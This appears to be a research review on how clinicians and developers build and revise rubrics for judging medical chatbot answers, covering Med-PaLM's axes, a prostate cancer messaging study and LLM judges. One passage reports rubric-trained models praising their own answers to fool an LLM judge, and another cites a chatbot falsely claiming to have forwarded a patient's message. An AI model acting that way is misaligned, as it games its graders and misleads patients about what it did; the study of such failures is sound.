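The overall judgement probably does remain tacit. Sadler (2009) argued in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that a list of separate criteria doesn't fully capture how an expert judges a student's work, and that relying on one can distort grades. If the same holds for medical answers, a team could ask clinicians for an overall rating as well as rubric scores, and look closely at answers where the two differ.

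A simpler possibility is that nobody had imagined the failure. For example, a chatbot might tell a patient that it has passed her message on to her doctor when it cannot send messages. Clinicians who have only ever supervised people are unlikely to think of forbidding this, but once they have seen it, they can write the criterion in one line. This explanation fits the evidence best. Five of the nine EvalGen participants wanted new criteria because they had seen a new type of bad output, and the dietitian ruled out carb cycling because a model had recommended it.

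But the same dietitian also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. She evidently objected to diets of this sort in general, and the outputs gave her more examples. One broader criterion might have covered all four. Gaps like this should shrink as teams build up lists of known failures, and software can already find some of them. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a system that compares several attempts at the same task and writes criteria from their differences instead of from a user's grades. The system would presumably have trouble catching a mistake that every attempt shares.

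A team can also miss a criterion because it has not yet seen two good aims conflict. It may agree that a model should be honest about a patient's outlook, and also that patients should decide how much they want to know. Then a man with pancreatic cancer asks what "stage 4" means, and the model's answer includes the median survival time. The answer is honest, but it doesn't let him decide whether to hear that figure, so the team now has to choose which aim takes priority. The nutrition experiment produced a milder conflict. One model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly foods raise blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

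A clearer case comes from outside medicine. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 practitioners at their company, all experienced in evaluating models, to write criteria for whether an email about an office Christmas party was inclusive. Some thought it should name every holiday that staff might celebrate, and others thought it should name none. The two groups would have to talk to resolve their disagreement, because reading more emails would not settle it. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that everyone affected have such discussions before the team relies on an LLM judge.

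Nobody has measured how often conflicts like these cause criteria to change. Teams can foresee some of them, since doctors have long argued about candour with dying patients, but it is harder to predict which ones a given model's outputs will raise. Of the four explanations, this one most strongly supports having clinicians and developers work together. The clinician in the pancreatic cancer example can spot the conflict, but whether a product should give survival figures unprompted depends partly on what the product is for, which the developers help decide.

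Finally, a criterion may depend on the model being tested. If a model rarely sends anyone to a doctor, the team will want to reward referral. If the next version sends everyone to the emergency department, including people with a mild cold, it will score well on that criterion, and the team will need another that penalizes needless referral. The team could have thought of this second criterion and put it into words from the start, but it was less important for the earlier model.

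The best evidence for this comes from a training experiment, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). Rezaei and colleagues point out that models trained on rubrics can pick up habits that the rubrics' writers had never seen. Some models learn to praise their own answers, for example by saying that the advice below is the most relevant, and this often fools the LLM judge. The researchers therefore kept adding criteria during training. At each step, a second model compared answers from the current version with answers from an earlier one and wrote criteria for differences that the existing rubric missed. The trained model did up to 8% better than one trained on fixed rubrics alone. The rubrics in the researchers' own test sets included none of the added criteria, so the model was not just being marked on what it had been taught. The model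 was small, the questions were general or scientific, and no patients were involved. Still, the results suggest that even a well-written rubric can go out of date when the model changes.

### Fitting the test to the model

If evaluators are allowed to change the criteria after reading outputs, they may fit the test to the model. The two EvalGen participants who changed "all" proper nouns to "most" could have been correcting an unreasonable rule or lowering the standard to what the model could manage, and the score goes up in either case. In the ibuprofen example, deleting the criterion about kidney disease raised answer A's score from 0.70 to 1.00. A team might delete it for a good reason, because a chatbot's first reply should be short, or for a bad one, because none of the models ever asked about kidney disease.

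Ashktorab and colleagues logged 131 evaluations as participants refined criteria for an LLM judge. When participants were scoring outputs one at a time, their most common change was to make a definition more specific (37% of changes), and many criteria ended up fitting only the example in front of them. One participant's criterion for a good news summary required details of a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, so it couldn't be used for other articles. Some participants changed their own expected verdicts to agree with the judge after reading its explanations. These changes may have been correct, and one participant said the judge had been more accurate than they were. But if people defer to the judge, a high rate of agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

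Making criteria stricter can also be unfair. If a team reads only one model's answers and writes a criterion for every fault it finds, that model will probably score lower than another model whose faults nobody has looked for.

A team that refused all revision would avoid these problems, but it would keep a rubric it knows is incomplete. In practice, teams do revise. The researchers who tested messages about prostate cancer changed their metrics along the way, and a team at the University of Notre Dame used an LLM judge specifically to provoke revision. Some partial remedies can help teams revise without fooling themselves.

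One option is to revise the criteria on some cases and score the models on others. A team might read answers to 50 patients' questions, change the rubric as much as it likes, then freeze it and score the models on 200 questions whose answers nobody on the team has read. Staff on the university writing course covered in *Exposía* (2026) did something similar. Two of them tried out the grading criteria on old student proposals, others commented, and they adjusted the definitions before the course began. Held-out cases expose a criterion that is too specific, because the one about Vivien Leigh's dress would fail all the other summaries. They help much less when a standard has been lowered, because "Most are proper nouns" is as easy to meet on new tweets as on old ones.

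The team should keep dated versions of the criteria so that someone can compare the new with the old and catch a lowered standard. The natural first version is the list that experts wrote before seeing any outputs, as Szymanski and colleagues advise. For each later change, the team can record the date, the reason and the answer that prompted it. It can also report scores under both the first version and the latest, so that if answer A's score jumps between the two, a reader can ask what happened to the kidney question. It also helps if the person who approves changes doesn't know which model would gain from them.

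If an LLM judge does the scoring, its version needs a date as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a change of judge as a change of measuring instrument, and finds that the size and direction of the effect of the change differed between proposal-style texts and code reviews. Switching to a judge from another model family was at least as disruptive as updating the existing judge. Fixing the version through a provider's interface may not be enough, because it doesn't guarantee that the underlying model stays the same.

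After a revision, the team also needs to grade its earlier outputs again. Otherwise it will be comparing a model scored under the old rubric with one scored under the new rubric. Shankar and colleagues point to teachers, who often update a rubric when they notice a common error and then regrade the assignments they have already marked. Regrading takes a lot of clinicians' time, because they have to repeat all their ratings after each revision unless the team regrades only a sample or only the criteria that changed.

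An LLM judge is far cheaper, but its verdicts may not change much when the criteria are revised. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria and leaving the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2% (both are families of open-weight models). Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only by hand, so some may have been faulty. Stronger judges may well do better. Even so, a team that changes a criterion and sees the scores barely move should check by hand before concluding that the change made no difference.

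Whoever regrades should not see the old scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing an LLM judge random scores, presented as genuine earlier evaluations, compromised its independence. Clinicians who remember their own earlier grades could have the same problem, like the EvalGen participant who marked outputs as bad to be consistent. A team can avoid this by mixing old answers with new ones, removing the dates and model names, and giving them to clinicians who weren't involved in the first round.

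## Med-PaLM: asking clinicians which qualities to rate

Revising and regrading only help a team that already has criteria. In 2022, researchers at Google had an exam score for their language model Flan-PaLM and had to decide what else to measure. The model had correctly answered 67.6% of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 17 percentage points more than the previous best. To find out how well it answered patients' questions, the researchers asked clinicians which qualities mattered in an answer. They called these qualities axes and had clinicians rate answers on them. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) posted the study as a preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, and published the final version in *Nature* under the same title (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023). The models are long out of date, but other researchers still use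 the axes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer decisions, credits this work and its successor with pioneering this way of scoring open medical answers.

### From focus groups to twelve questions

The researchers started with six axes from CHARD, an existing method for judging health-related text from language models. These covered signs of correct and incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The researchers then held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to find further axes, and added axes for scientific consensus, harm, completeness and bias.

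| Axis | What the rater judged | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (two axes) | Any sign of a correct reading of the question, and any sign of a misreading | Earlier method |
| Recall (two axes) | Any relevant or correct fact, and any irrelevant or incorrect one | Earlier method |
| Reasoning (two axes) | Any correct step of reasoning, and any incorrect one | Earlier method |
| Scientific consensus | How the answer relates to what the scientific and clinical community accepts | Added |
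| Extent of possible harm | How bad the harm could be | Added |
| Likelihood of possible harm | How probable the harm is | Added |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | Anything the answer should not contain | Added |
| Missing content | Anything the answer should not have left out | Added |
| Possible bias | Anything wrong or inapplicable for a particular group of patients | Added |

The added axes are closer to what a patient would worry about. An answer can be soundly reasoned but omit a crucial warning, and the axis for missing content lets a rater record this. In the ibuprofen example, a rater could mark answer A down for not asking about kidney disease, even if nobody had written a criterion about it. But raters recorded only that something was missing and whether it had great or little clinical importance, so a developer reading the ratings would not learn that answer A should have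 asked about kidney disease.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the clinicians. The methods section covers the focus groups in one sentence, without giving the number of participants or what they asked for. The researchers might have thought of harm and bias without the clinicians.

### Turning consensus and harm into questions

"Agreement with scientific consensus" could mean many things, so the researchers gave raters three options. Raters could say that an answer was in line with a prevailing consensus, such as a well-accepted clinical guideline, that it was opposed to one, or that there was no clear consensus on the question. An answer not rated "in line" was therefore not necessarily wrong.

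When rating harm, raters considered only physical and mental health, not financial or moral harm. They assumed that a patient or clinician might act on the answer, and judged severity and likelihood separately. The severity options, which run from no harm to death, came from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's format for reporting safety events.

Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question doesn't warn that the two drugs together can damage the kidneys. A rater might call the possible harm severe but unlikely, since most people with healthy kidneys would probably be fine. With only one question about harm, one rater might have judged severity and another likelihood. Splitting the question removes that ambiguity, but the rater still has to guess the patient's age and kidney function. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the format is meant for harm during actual care, where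 physicians' estimates of severity already vary a lot, and they treat their own ratings as subjective estimates.

Three clinicians then tested the questions by rating the same 25 answers from each of three datasets. The researchers interviewed them and revised the wording and response options. They also wrote instructions with example ratings, and kept changing these until the clinicians' ratings converged.

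Nine clinicians from the UK, the US and India then rated the main set of answers, with one clinician rating each answer. A separate group of clinicians wrote the reference answers used for comparison.

### What the exam score had hidden

The nine clinicians rated answers to 140 health questions from the public without knowing who or what had written each answer. Five lay people in India also rated how helpful the answers were. Besides Flan-PaLM, the researchers tested Med-PaLM, a version they had tuned on 65 example answers from clinicians.

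| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Contained information wrong for some group | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Were helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

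Flan-PaLM had set a record on the exam, yet clinicians thought that almost a third of its answers could lead to harm. Its exam score of 67.6% can't be compared directly with its consensus score of 61.9%, because they come from different questions. A more useful comparison is with the clinicians' own answers, which scored 31 points higher on consensus. The exam score also came from a vote over 11 attempts at each question, whereas a patient normally sees only one. Without the vote, Singhal and colleagues got 60.3%.

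Med-PaLM provides the clearest evidence that the exam missed something. It scored 67.2% on the exam, according to Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. The two models therefore had nearly the same exam score, but were 31 points apart on consensus.

Results also differed between axes, which a single overall score would have hidden. Tuning greatly reduced omissions but did not reduce inappropriate or incorrect content. The share of answers with such content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%, a difference of about four answers in 140 that could easily be chance. The clinicians' share was 1.4%, and chance could not easily explain the gap between them and Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to write longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. Raters saw possible harm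 in only 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers, so most of these faults can't have seemed dangerous to them.

Lay raters also scored Med-PaLM 11 points below the clinicians on helpfulness, although it matched them on consensus. The added axes came from focus groups and interviews with clinicians, so patients might have asked for different ones.

### Consultation or joint decision

Clinicians clearly influenced one of the six decisions in an evaluation, the choice of criteria, and the three who tried out the questions also influenced the scoring. The researchers chose the goal and the cases. They set no weights or pass mark, because they reported each axis separately and used the clinicians' answers as the standard of comparison. The published method includes no step that gave clinicians a say in the final list of axes or let them change it after the nine raters had seen the models' answers.

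This consultation was useful because the added axes produced most of the findings that matter to patients, but it fell short of co-design.

Singhal and colleagues call the framework a pilot and say its axes are subjective and incomplete. They note that scientific consensus changes over time, reflects past discrimination, and may not exist for conditions that mainly affect groups with little power, and that views of harm differ between populations. They suggest using participatory research to find more items, and having both experts and the people who will use the technology review the items.

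They also regret having only one rater per answer. The study of the next model, Med-PaLM 2, had at least three raters assess each answer independently. Singhal and colleagues found very good agreement between raters (kappa above 0.8) on ten of the twelve axes, and lower agreement (still above 0.6) on missing content and unnecessary content. Bologna and colleagues' physicians also found this kind of judgement hard.

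### Rebuilding the question about bias

Raters had very good agreement on bias, among other axes, but this probably means little because most of the original questions mentioned no particular group of patients, so raters had few occasions to answer yes. A Google team that overlapped with the first one later rebuilt this part of the framework and involved outside experts much more closely. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the new criteria were developed.

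The work began with a standing panel of nine US experts in fields such as law, housing, public education and medicine. The panel saw the old bias question and discussed whom a medical model might harm, what the draft list of harms lacked and which items to add. It also commented on several early versions of the rubric. Five physicians then tried a draft of the rubric on six provocative questions, which led to more changes.

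The researchers changed the criteria again after reading Med-PaLM 2's answers. They noticed that the model sometimes failed to challenge a prejudiced assumption in a question, so they added an item for that failure. This is the same kind of criteria drift that the EvalGen participants showed. After pilot ratings, the researchers also split one item into two, separating inaccuracy for some groups from failure to include them.

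The team replaced the single yes-or-no question with six dimensions of bias. Besides the three just mentioned, they cover stereotypes, ignoring social causes of unequal health, and withholding information or resources from some groups. The team also released EquityMedQA, seven datasets with 4,619 examples designed to provoke biased answers. One dataset contains questions about tropical diseases, and two contain pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race or location.

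Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings. They reported substantially more bias than raters had with the old question, though not necessarily because the new criteria were better. Bias had previously been one of twelve items to rate, but these raters judged only bias, so some may have marked a generally poor answer as biased.

The ratings also depended on who gave them. On a mixed set of ordinary and provocative questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and health equity experts in 22.0%, while members of the public reported it more often than either group. On EquityMedQA, however, the two expert groups were close (14.1% and 12.6%). Agreement within groups ranged from modest to poor, depending on the statistic used to measure it.

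Even with a carefully built criterion, raters can miss a biased answer. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts marked it as biased. The answer would pass under a majority vote but fail if one objection were enough to reject it.

This process comes closer to co-design than the focus groups, because the panel could react to drafts and propose items. Pfohl and colleagues still wrote the rubrics, and members of the public rated answers but did not help define bias. It is unclear from the study which of its many steps improved the criteria, since nobody compared rubrics made with and without the panel.

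### The axes in other hands

Other teams have used the axes in settings that the original clinicians never discussed. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024), in *AfriMed-QA*, adapted them for questions from African clinicians and the public, and added a criterion for whether an answer suited the local context. Advice that is correct in the US may require a drug or scanner that a local clinic lacks. The 58 clinicians judged correctness, omissions and harm, while the 321 lay raters judged relevance and helpfulness but not correctness. Both groups rated local fit.

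A later study can also keep an axis's name but change what it measures. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Large Language Models Between ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, scored answers about asthma on seven dimensions based on Google's framework. They defined "potential bias" as whether an answer contains irrelevant or inaccurate information, which the original framework counted as incorrect content. DeepSeek-v3 got full marks on this dimension in both English and Chinese. A reader who knows the original framework might conclude that the answers suited every group of patients, although nobody had checked this.

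Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough revision in *HealMed*, a benchmark in nine languages. An LLM judge gives each open answer five scores from 1 to 5, and the overall score is their average. Applicability to different groups is now a separate flag that doesn't affect the score. *HealMed* again combines severity and likelihood of harm, which the Google team had rated separately, into a single scale. "Very low likelihood of harm" scores 5 and "possible death" scores 1, so an answer with a tiny risk of death fits both descriptions.

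Averaging also gives every scale equal weight without anyone discussing whether it should. An answer with four 5s and a 1 for safety averages 4.2, the same as an answer with one 5 and four 4s. A clinician would probably release the second and block the first. Physicians reviewed the benchmark's translations and rated a sample of answers, but the paper doesn't describe consulting them about the new scales.

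In that sample, the judge and the physicians seem to have applied the scales differently. On 45 answers per language, concordance between their scores (1 would be perfect) was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge can't replace the experts. In Japanese, the judge scored answers an average of 0.76 points lower than the physicians did, and the gap was largest when rating agreement with the reference answer.

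## Prostate cancer messages: three rounds of evaluation with a clinical team

Researchers from MIT, the Mayo Clinic and Cornell wanted to know whether a chatbot could draft replies to the messages that prostate cancer patients send through the online portal of the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Clinicians there graded a small batch of replies, discussed the criteria with the researchers, changed them and graded again. They had more say over the criteria than the focus groups behind Med-PaLM. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) describe this process, which they call Research through Evaluation, in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*.

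The chatbot could look up a patient's notes, test results and treatment. It ran on GPT-4o, according to *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same gradings. The researchers took 157 questions (158 in some tables) from 90 patients whose cancer had not spread. The care team had already answered each question, and the chatbot wrote its own reply.

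| Who | Part in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Two nurse practitioners | Gave interviews before the grading and suggested qualities to rate |
| C1 and C2, residents | Graded in all three rounds |
| C3, resident | Graded in Round 3 |
| C4, chief resident | Reviewed 41 replies on which graders differed |
| C5, senior radiation oncologist | Settled the last 2 replies |
| Four nurses | Estimated how long each question would take to answer |

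The five doctors also discussed the results after Rounds 1 and 2. Each doctor and nurse practitioner received 70 dollars. Even at a minute per reply, the final round alone would have taken a resident more than five hours.

### What changed between rounds

The first metrics (the researchers' word for criteria) were completeness, correctness, conciseness and trustworthiness, which came from earlier research and the nurse practitioners' advice. In Round 1, C1 and C2 saw both replies to each of 30 questions side by side, knew which was which, and judged which was better on each metric. They tended to prefer the care team's replies.

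The clinicians found the comparison hard because two good replies could focus on different things. No one had defined the metrics, either. C1 agreed with everything in one reply except a recommendation of ibuprofen for someone with new urinary symptoms, and C2 found it hard to give any credit to a reply that was even a third wrong. They had no guidance on how much a single bad recommendation should count against a reply.

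In Round 2 the clinicians graded replies to 15 other questions one at a time, from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. Now they disagreed about what "correct" meant. C2 thought phenazopyridine, which relieves bladder pain, wasn't exactly wrong for one patient, but would normally have recommended tamsulosin. Completeness was also hard to judge, because the care team often dealt with the most urgent question and asked the patient to phone about the rest, and the data did not include the phone call.

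| Change | Reason | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After Round 1, blind grading of single replies replaced side-by-side comparison | Knowing the source could bias graders | Clinician graders |
| After Round 1, a question about how much editing a reply needs | The chatbot is supposed to save clinicians work | C4 |
| After Round 1, written definitions, revised after Round 2 | Graders read the metrics differently | Clinician graders |
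| After Round 2, empathy replaced trustworthiness | Clinicians could not judge trust on a patient's behalf | Clinician graders |
| After Round 2, clarity replaced conciseness | No separate reason given | Researchers, after discussions |
| After Round 2, an estimate of the time needed to answer | To fit the chatbot's purpose | Researchers, after discussions |

The graders did not always agree on changes. C2 wanted to remove the "neutral" option because graders rarely chose it, but others kept it for cases that might need a senior opinion.

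The dates in the table are somewhat uncertain because the study's *Supplementary Information* already lists clarity and empathy scores for Round 2. Some of the averages for that round also don't fit 15 replies from each source, since 15 whole-number scores cannot average 4.10.

The clinicians shaped both the criteria and the scoring method, and C4's question connected the criteria to the goal. The researchers had already chosen the goal and the cases, and nobody set a pass mark. Clinicians had also helped design the chatbot's inputs and outputs, which may have given some of them a stake in its success.

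### From trustworthiness to empathy

Before any grading, a nurse practitioner said that "clear, empathetic responses" build trust. The researchers made trustworthiness a metric and defined it as tone and context that give the patient confidence. In Round 1, the graders only had to say which reply was more trustworthy.

By the end of Round 2, the graders said they could not assess trust from a patient's perspective. C4 said that a reply might seem appropriate to a patient but not to a clinician. The graders considered replacing trust with either positivity or empathy. C1 pointed out that positivity depends on how many positive words a reply contains, while empathy has more to do with understanding the patient's situation. They chose empathy, which the final rubric defines as "understanding and sensitivity to the patient's emotional state". Under this rubric, graders consider whether the reply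 acknowledges the patient's concerns, has a compassionate tone and makes the patient feel heard.

This is criteria drift. The graders discovered during grading that they couldn't rate trust, which had seemed like a reasonable criterion. They did not discover empathy this way, because the nurse practitioner had already mentioned it. Replacing trust with empathy only partly solves the problem, since a clinician still has to guess whether a patient would feel heard. The empathy score also doesn't measure whether the patient would be right to rely on the reply. A warm message that recommends the wrong drug can score 5 for empathy, and only the correctness score would reflect the error. Patients could have said whether they trusted the replies, but the researchers did not recruit any because the messages contained confidential health information.

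### How the replies scored

In Round 3, C1, C2 and C3 graded the whole set without knowing the source of each reply.

| Average score out of 5 | Care team | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.59 | 4.48 |
| Correctness | 4.59 | 4.29 |
| Clarity | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| Empathy | 4.49 | 4.61 |

The largest gap, 0.30 points, was in correctness. The chatbot's lead on empathy came entirely from C1 and C2, because C3 gave both sources an average of 4.43. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2024) had posted an earlier version of the companion paper, under the same title, when only C1 and C2 had graded the full set. At that point the chatbot also led on clarity, by 4.91 to 4.90, but adding a third grader reversed the order.

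C4's question about editing distinguished the chatbot's replies from the care team's more usefully. Fewer of the chatbot's replies were ready to send unedited, and more needed major editing or were unusable. The question also revealed faults that the other scores understated. For example, when one patient asked whether to resume tamsulosin after cataract surgery, the care team's reply averaged 4.7 for correctness, 5.0 for clarity and 4.5 for empathy, but only 3.0 for completeness, and its editing grade was "would not use this".

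The time estimates are less convincing. In the 2025 paper, Hao and colleagues calculated that the chatbot could save nurses 5.2 minutes per message and clinicians 2.4. They took the time each group expected to need for a reply and subtracted 1.19 minutes for reading the question and the draft. This calculation omits the time needed to edit the draft or check it against the patient's record. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, few clinicians in live pilots of similar tools used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed edits, and measured time savings were inconsistent.

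### Four models as graders

The researchers then gave the final rubric to four language models, without example gradings. The table shows the sum of the four average scores, out of a maximum of 20.

| Grader | Care team | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 18.52 | 18.19 |
| GPT-4 | 19.45 | 17.70 |
| GPT-4o | 15.83 | 17.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.14 | 15.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13.57 | 15.50 |

Hao and colleagues write that all four models rated the chatbot higher, but the scores they report for GPT-4 show the opposite. Someone may have swapped the two figures. The other three models rated the chatbot higher on every metric, including correctness, which the clinicians had found to be its clearest weakness.

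A general bias towards model-written text seems a more likely explanation for the models' scores than the one Hao and colleagues suspect, which is that models recognise and favour their own writing. GPT-4o probably wrote the model-written replies, but its preference for them was 1.87 points, slightly smaller than Gemini's (1.91) and Llama's (1.93). The clinicians may also have been biased, because they worked in the department whose replies they were grading, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that they might have guessed the source from the tone. The models were given the written rubric but not the discussions behind it, so they may have lacked some of what the clinicians had agreed on.

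### Whether the rounds improved the metrics

C2 said that grading became much clearer after the changes, and C1 was glad to have started with a small batch instead of having to regrade everything. Their comments are good evidence that the process helped them, but better metrics should also show up in the grades. One sign would be higher agreement, which the researchers measured with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies:

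ICC = (variance between replies) / (variance between replies + variance between graders of the same reply)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values near or below 0 mean that one grader's score is almost useless for predicting another's score for the same reply.

| Metric | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
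| Conciseness, later clarity | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, later empathy | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

By this measure, agreement was lower on every metric in Round 3 than in Round 1. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the ICC, like kappa, tends to be low when most replies get similar scores, as they did in Round 3. The tasks also differed, as one round involved choosing between two labelled replies and the other involved scoring a single reply.

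By contrast, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from between 0.30 and 0.61 in Round 1 to between 0.53 and 0.81 in Round 3, but these figures can't establish that agreement rose. The two measures were almost the same in Round 2, so the wide gap between them in Round 3 suggests a mistake or a difference in the data used. Two of the four final alphas are also above 0.667, although a note in the *Supplementary Information* lists them all as below it.

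Even a real rise in agreement would have been hard to attribute to the metrics, because C1 and C2 graded in every round and could have improved with practice. Hao and colleagues say that the rounds acted as a form of training. When only C1 and C2 had graded the full set, their scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.63, depending on the metric. Correlation and ICC are different statistics, but agreement seems to have dropped considerably once C3's grades were added. C3 may have missed some of the discussions that produced the rubric, since the 2024 version already used the final rubric but lists only four doctors and no third resident. The 2026 paper, however, says all five doctors attended. If C3 did miss some, the agreement between C1 and C2 may have come more from those discussions than from the rubric's wording.

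Regrading the same replies could have separated these effects. Round 3 covered the entire set, so C1 and C2 probably saw the 45 earlier questions again, but the researchers don't compare the old and new grades. If C1 and C2 did see those questions again, the blinding was also weaker than it seems, because they had already seen 30 pairs with the sources shown. A cleaner test would give the first rubric to one group of new clinicians and the final rubric to another, and have both grade the same replies.

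Higher agreement would not make the metrics valid. The editing question is the best reason to think validity improved, because it measures something close to what the chatbot is for. But after three rounds the rubric still had no separate metric for harm, which the Med-PaLM researchers had included from the start, and no guidance on whether a reply should ask the patient for missing information. One man wrote that his urine stream had slowed to a dribble after his first radiation treatment. The care team asked whether his bladder felt empty after urinating and whether he was urinating more often, and their reply scored 5.0 on all four metrics. The chatbot gave general tips and suggested phenazopyridine, and its reply scored 2.3 for both completeness and correctness. The graders evidently valued the care team's questions, but a new grader would not learn that from the rubric.

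### Which findings outlast the model

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of its shortfall on correctness is weak evidence about current models. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, ran a follow-up at the Mayo Clinic with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are newer but no longer the latest. They kept the four final metrics and the editing scale. Six clinicians judged that about 70% of these models' drafts needed no editing, compared with about 28% of drafts from the tool built into the hospital's records software. The six did not grade any replies written by clinicians, so the study can't show whether the care team's replies would still have been rated better.

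The six clinicians still disagreed about "correctness" after the change of model. Their agreement, on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, was only 0.25 for correctness, compared with 0.61 for empathy and 0.58 for completeness. The gap in the metrics also remained. All three systems recommended a blood test every six months to a patient for whom this was inappropriate, but Cao and colleagues did not count such errors systematically.

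Other research also seems to support the models' strength in empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pools studies in which models beat physicians on empathy by about one standard deviation, a far bigger lead than C1 and C2 recorded. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with less agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm, so it is risky to add empathy and correctness into one total, as the comparison out of 20 does.

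The editing question remains useful with newer models, but the answer depends on who would do the editing. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save only 24% of the edits. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saved 26%. A draft that C1 would send unchanged might therefore need heavy editing by a colleague, even if both agreed it was correct.

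## Twelve weeks with a chatbot team: how experts and developers write criteria together

A fuller account of how experts and developers discuss criteria comes from education rather than medicine. The experts were educators at a university's teaching centre, where they advise lecturers in private, and they were helping to build a chatbot that gives similar advice.

Szymanski, who led the experiment in which dietitians and maths teachers wrote criteria, spent June to August 2025 with the chatbot team. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes those twelve weeks. Szymanski observed meetings and workshops for 70.8 hours, read the team's messages, and interviewed the three developers and the experts towards the end. The account includes decisions that published evaluations usually leave out, but it depends heavily on one person's reading of events,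 because Szymanski led the analysis and sometimes helped run the sessions with experts.

The developers were a project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. A scholar of teaching from the centre set the project's vision and requirements and met with them twice a week. This expert therefore had a large say in the goal, unlike the clinicians behind Med-PaLM and the prostate cancer study. Other experts from the centre joined at particular points to work on criteria, review answers or supply training data.

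The practical problems should carry over to medicine, because clinicians also have little spare time, hold confidential conversations and rely on judgement that is hard to write down. Clinicians may not agree as easily as the educators, who worked at one institution and had similar backgrounds. Bad advice about medicines can kill someone, so a medical team has less room to leave criteria rough than a team building a teaching chatbot. The educators trusted the project because colleagues ran it, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

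Some form of collaboration between experts and developers seems common. In interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 19 people who build products on language models described continuing work with experts. One of the 19 worked in healthcare. But the 15 include cases ranging from designing criteria together to having lawyers check answers for legal accuracy, so the figure doesn't show how many experts could change the criteria.

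### Working around scarce expert time

The developers wanted sample conversations between lecturers and consultants, both to train the chatbot and to compare with its answers. They first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up because recording might put lecturers off and damage their trust in the centre. They then staged conversations with four people who had teaching experience, but the transcripts were full of fillers and short replies and took too much work to clean.

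Next they built a simulator, in which a language model played a lecturer with a problem. Eighteen experts typed advice to it in their own time for hourly pay, producing more than 130 dialogues. That was still too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues in the same style. They had no time to check these directly, so they checked only the trained chatbot's output.

Each workaround saved experts time but moved the chatbot's training further from anything an expert had written. This probably made the criteria more important, because they were one of the few remaining ways to use experts' standards to catch bad advice.

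### From the developers' draft to the experts' edits

The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice and found them generic. The project manager rated the draft six out of ten and thought experts could raise it to about nine, though nobody measured this. The plan was for experts to set the standard and for an LLM judge to apply it to more answers than the experts could read.

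The developers chose workshops over written requests because they thought experts would otherwise struggle to find the time. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, which took nine hours of expert time.

| Step | What the experts did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Heard about the project, the purpose of the criteria and the LLM judge | Some still lost track of what they were evaluating |
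| Draft | Read the criteria alone, discussed them and edited a shared document | The guiding questions for the judge became more descriptive |
| Comparison | Read the chatbot's answers next to the judge's ratings | Experts clarified wording, adjusted scales and added context |
| Trial | Talked to the chatbot themselves | They found usability problems but made no major changes to the criteria |

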